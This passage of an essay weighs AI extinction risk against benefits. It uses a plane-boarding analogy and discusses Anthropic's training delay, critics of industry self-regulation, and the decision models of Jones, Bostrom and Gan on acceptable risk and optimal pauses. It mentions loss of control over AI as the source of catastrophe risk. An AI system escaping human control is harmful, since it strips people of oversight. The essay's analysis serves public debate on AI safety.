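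Anthropic has taken some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The two-lab table is therefore exaggerated in one respect, because a company can slow down a little without giving up the race.

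Critics doubt that this is enough to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If models reach a dangerous level after six more generations, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China isn't that long, he wants an early pause followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable."

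### Hype and regulatory capture

Some people don't believe the pilots are worried. When Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that AI might soon build its own successors, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, posted that the big companies were all joining a "hype train." Scientific American notes that skeptics can read such warnings as business strategy.

CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has called the fear of AI a "panic." He has also called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies shape their industry's rules for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Anthropic does have a lot to gain, since a limit on everyone's speed could keep it in front.

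The charge fits some of his proposals better than others. A rich company can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But a compulsory wait after training a frontier model would hurt the leading company most, because it would give the others time to catch up. Self-interest also doesn't show that the danger is invented. An airline that lobbies for expensive safety rules may want to ruin its smaller competitors and still be right that the rules are needed.

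Sacks would rather the companies slowed down without asking for anything in return. In the two-lab example, this means asking each lab to risk getting 18. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline the companies. Liability could change the labs' payoffs by making racing more expensive, and it may work for accidents that leave someone able to sue. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs and no court, so the threat of damages can't deter the outcome that the plane analogy is about.

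Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace, whatever its motives. The public seems to agree. In a 2023 poll that Public Citizen cites, 82 percent of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. But the public has little confidence in government either. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, and that few think either major party would handle it better than the other.

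## What happens to those who do not board?

People who refuse advanced AI would give up any benefits it might bring and still face the dangers it might have removed. Whether a 10 percent risk is worth taking depends on how much they would give up and how safe they would be without it.

Harris's question is easy to answer because an ordinary traveler is safe at the gate and has little to gain from the trip. People in a city under bombardment might board a plane they would never take on vacation.

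### A rule for boarding

The comparison takes only a little algebra. Give death a value of 0. Let *S* be the value of a passenger's life after staying and *D* its value after arriving. The chance of a crash is *p*, and the chance of dying while staying is *q*. Boarding is better only if

(1 − p)D > (1 − q)S

The highest acceptable crash risk is therefore

1 − (1 − q)S/D

Both *S* and *D* cover the rest of the passenger's life, not just the trip. Here are three cases, with *S* set to 1:

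| What the passenger expects | D | q | Highest acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better life, and a safe gate | 1.05 | 0 | 4.8% |
| A slightly better life, and a dangerous gate | 1.05 | 5% | 9.5% |
| A much better life, and a safe gate | 1.5 | 0 | 33% |

A 10 percent risk is too high in the first two cases and easily low enough in the third. If staying at the gate is safe, boarding has to make the rest of a passenger's life at least 11 percent better to justify that risk. No vacation improves a life that much, so refusing to board seems obvious. But someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably think that AI would.

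The 5 percent in the middle row has to be a danger that boarding would remove. If passengers would face the same pandemic or nuclear war after landing, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and *q* cancels. So anyone who cites the world's other dangers as a reason to build AI has to explain how AI would reduce them.

### Waiting for an inspection

Passengers may also be able to wait while mechanics check the plane. In the third case, the crash risk is 10 percent, so boarding now is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is better than staying home. If an inspection would halve the risk and the delay would reduce the value of arriving by 2 percent, waiting is worth 0.95 × 1.5 × 0.98, or about 1.40, which is better than boarding now.

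So even if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, that doesn't mean anyone should build it now. Larger benefits don't change this, because doubling *D* doubles the value of both boarding and waiting, so waiting is still better. Large benefits are a reason to board eventually, but they justify hurrying only if delay puts a large part of them at risk.

All this requires that delay reduce the risk. If the mechanics don't reduce it, the late flight is worth 1.32, less than leaving at once. With a 2 percent loss from delay, they have to bring the risk below about 8.2 percent for waiting to be better.

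An inspection can help even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose one plane in ten has a fault that is certain to bring it down, the other nine are safe, and the inspectors find every fault but can't fix any. People with tickets for a faulty plane go home and the rest fly late, which is worth about 1.42 on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this kind of benefit mathematically. They distinguish learning that comes with time from learning that comes as a company scales up its technology. Their model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. That option has value only if people would actually stop. They prove that when regulators don't know how a company learns, a speed limit that they adjust as evidence comes in gives the best guaranteed outcome.

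Nobody knows how much risk a year of AI safety research removes, and Gan (2026) treats this as the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under one alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still giving safety research any computing power it can spare. The risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

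Those figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year. Waiting also carries some risk, because existing models can still do harm during a pause.

### How much risk is growth worth?

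In his 2023 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. It is unrelated to Harris and Raskin's talk of the same title.

In Jones's simplest model, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show the trade-off. He takes a year of life to be worth six times a year's consumption, based on the values economists usually put on an American life. A 1 percent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their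 consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which economists measure with a *coefficient of risk aversion*. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a total risk of 4 percent. At a coefficient of 3, they should accept a total risk of 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the start, and they shouldn't use the AI at all.

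Jones's second model is closer to the plane analogy, because people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI. His formula for the highest acceptable risk is the boarding rule with *q* set to zero. He compares an AI that only makes people richer with one that also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
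|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little in the lower two rows. At a coefficient of 2, it would raise a person's well-being only from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale, and ordinary economic growth would provide part of that anyway. The extra years of life from better medicine don't lose their value in the same way. They also directly offset the risk of extinction, which is itself a loss of years of life.

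A fairly cautious person should therefore refuse a 10 percent risk if AI offers only wealth, and accept it if AI would double their lifespan. So how much risk to accept depends much more on what people expect AI to do for medicine than for the economy.

Jones's model leaves out delay, though Jones says that waiting until the risk is lower may be best. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported cases in which some pause is optimal.

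### Surgery instead of roulette

Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which responds to people who think that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction justifies an indefinite halt. He points out that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He writes that developing it is "more like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove ..." than like playing Russian roulette. His patient has severe heart disease and can have the operation now, wait for a better surgeon or go without. This comparison improves on the plane analogy because it includes the danger of refusing and the option of waiting.

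His main assumptions are that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if everyone's death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He counts only people who are alive today. With these figures, the boarding rule gives a highest acceptable risk of 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, the same as in the third boarding case, because 60 years is one and a half times 40.

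The 97 percent applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom gets more moderate results when people can wait for safety research to lower the risk. These are some of his best waiting times, with a row for the plane's 10 percent added using his formula:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
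| 5% | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The formula exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which follows from an average of 40 remaining years of life if the rate never changes. But death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population.

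The difference in death rates is large enough to change the answer from boarding now to waiting. If safety research removes a tenth of a 10 percent risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by one percentage point. That outweighs 0.8 percent of people dying in the meantime, but not 2.5 percent. With the lower death rate, his formula gives a best wait of about four and a half years instead of none, or a little less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

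Bostrom also argues that a pause does the most good late, when researchers have a finished system to test. In his eight scenarios for how fast safety research might progress, the best pause at that stage ranges from zero to about 16 months if the initial risk is 20 percent. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." For the plane, this means building it quickly and testing it before anyone boards. That is closer to Harris's demand for an inspection than a reader might expect from the 97 percent figure.

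In the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible," which is more accurate because the result depends on unproven medicine. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push the work to less careful countries, or let computing power build up until progress resumes with a dangerous jump.

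### Passengers who aren't born yet

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to leaving out future generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work made so much of them. A crash would prevent their lives as well as ending those of the passengers. Suppose their lives have a total value of *F* whether today's people stay or arrive safely. If the gate is safe, the highest acceptable risk becomes

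(D − S)/(D + F)

With *S* = 1, *D* = 1.5 and *F* = 10, it falls from 33 percent to 4.3 percent.

Jones shows that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, at a coefficient of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too.

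That result assumes that people who refuse AI never find another way to halve the death rate. If they could get the same medicine a century later, most future generations would lose nothing from the delay, but they would never exist if humanity went extinct. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong argument for delaying AI but a weaker one for never building it. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction.

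Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, but that he thinks it is worth working out what follows from those interests.

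Many existing people also care about what happens after they die, and not all of them want to live for centuries. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would take the deal. Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

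Both models also treat a chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing that share of the population for certain. Bostrom's simple rule would permit killing 96 percent of people if the rest then lived for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as a different kind of loss, and that accounting for this could lower his limits.

### Who gets the benefits?

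The boarding rule uses the same *D* for every passenger. Suppose instead that one passenger in ten arrives to a life worth 6 and the other nine to a life worth 1, the same as before. The average is still 1.5, so the rule still allows a 33 percent risk. But those nine gain nothing from the trip and, if staying at the gate is safe, shouldn't accept any risk.

In Jones's model, poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra income improves their lives more. Bostrom similarly thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching those people. Bostrom says his paper does not cover the wider question of who would profit.

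Some passengers might face an outcome worse than death. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion worries that powerful people could make AI loyal to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Another replied that if machines did everything better than humans, there would be no economic reason for forced labor, though the danger of cruelty would remain. If the bad outcome is worth −1 instead of 0, the highest acceptable risk in the third boarding case drops from 33 to 20 percent.

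### Other cures

The case for launching superintelligence is weaker if people could live much longer without it. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that biotechnology will greatly extend life on its own. Bostrom does consider what would happen if death rates fell before launch. In one such scenario, with a starting risk of 20 percent and a low discount rate (so that future years count for nearly as much as present ones), the best wait is about five years. He also suggests that waiting 50 years to launch might make sense if people were confident that medicine would soon slow aging by 90 percent.

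Longer lives from ordinary medicine would weaken the case for hurrying more than the case for boarding at all. If medicine gave people 200 more years instead of 40, the boarding rule would still allow an 86 percent risk for a chance at 1,400 years. But far fewer people would die while waiting for a safer launch.

In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He noted that this progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, people could get some of the benefits of superintelligence without boarding the plane.

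### The narrow path

Harris (2025) wants people to keep using AI under different rules. *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of his April 2025 TED talk, describes two bad outcomes. If companies release powerful AI to everyone without controls, he expects chaos, with more fraud, hacking and biological weapons. If governments restrict it to a few trusted companies or states, he expects a dystopia in which those few have too much power. He proposes a path between them where "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level." In the transcript of the talk itself, he describes a future in which "we're still rolling out AI, but with different incentives."

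His modest first steps would be to restrict AI companions for children, make developers liable for harm their products cause, resist mass surveillance and protect whistleblowers. He cites the nuclear test ban treaty and the restraint shown by the United States and China over editing human embryos as evidence that countries can cooperate.

Most of these steps have little to do with extinction through loss of control, the danger behind the 10 percent in his plane analogy. Harris says the narrow path assumes AI is controllable, then argues that nobody can reliably control it yet. His answer to that problem is for countries to agree that the present course is unacceptable and look for another, "even if we don't know what it is yet." He is asking for a delay without knowing how engineers would use the time. Whistleblower protection is the most relevant of his concrete proposals, because it would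 let engineers who fear a disaster warn the public without giving up millions of dollars in stock options.
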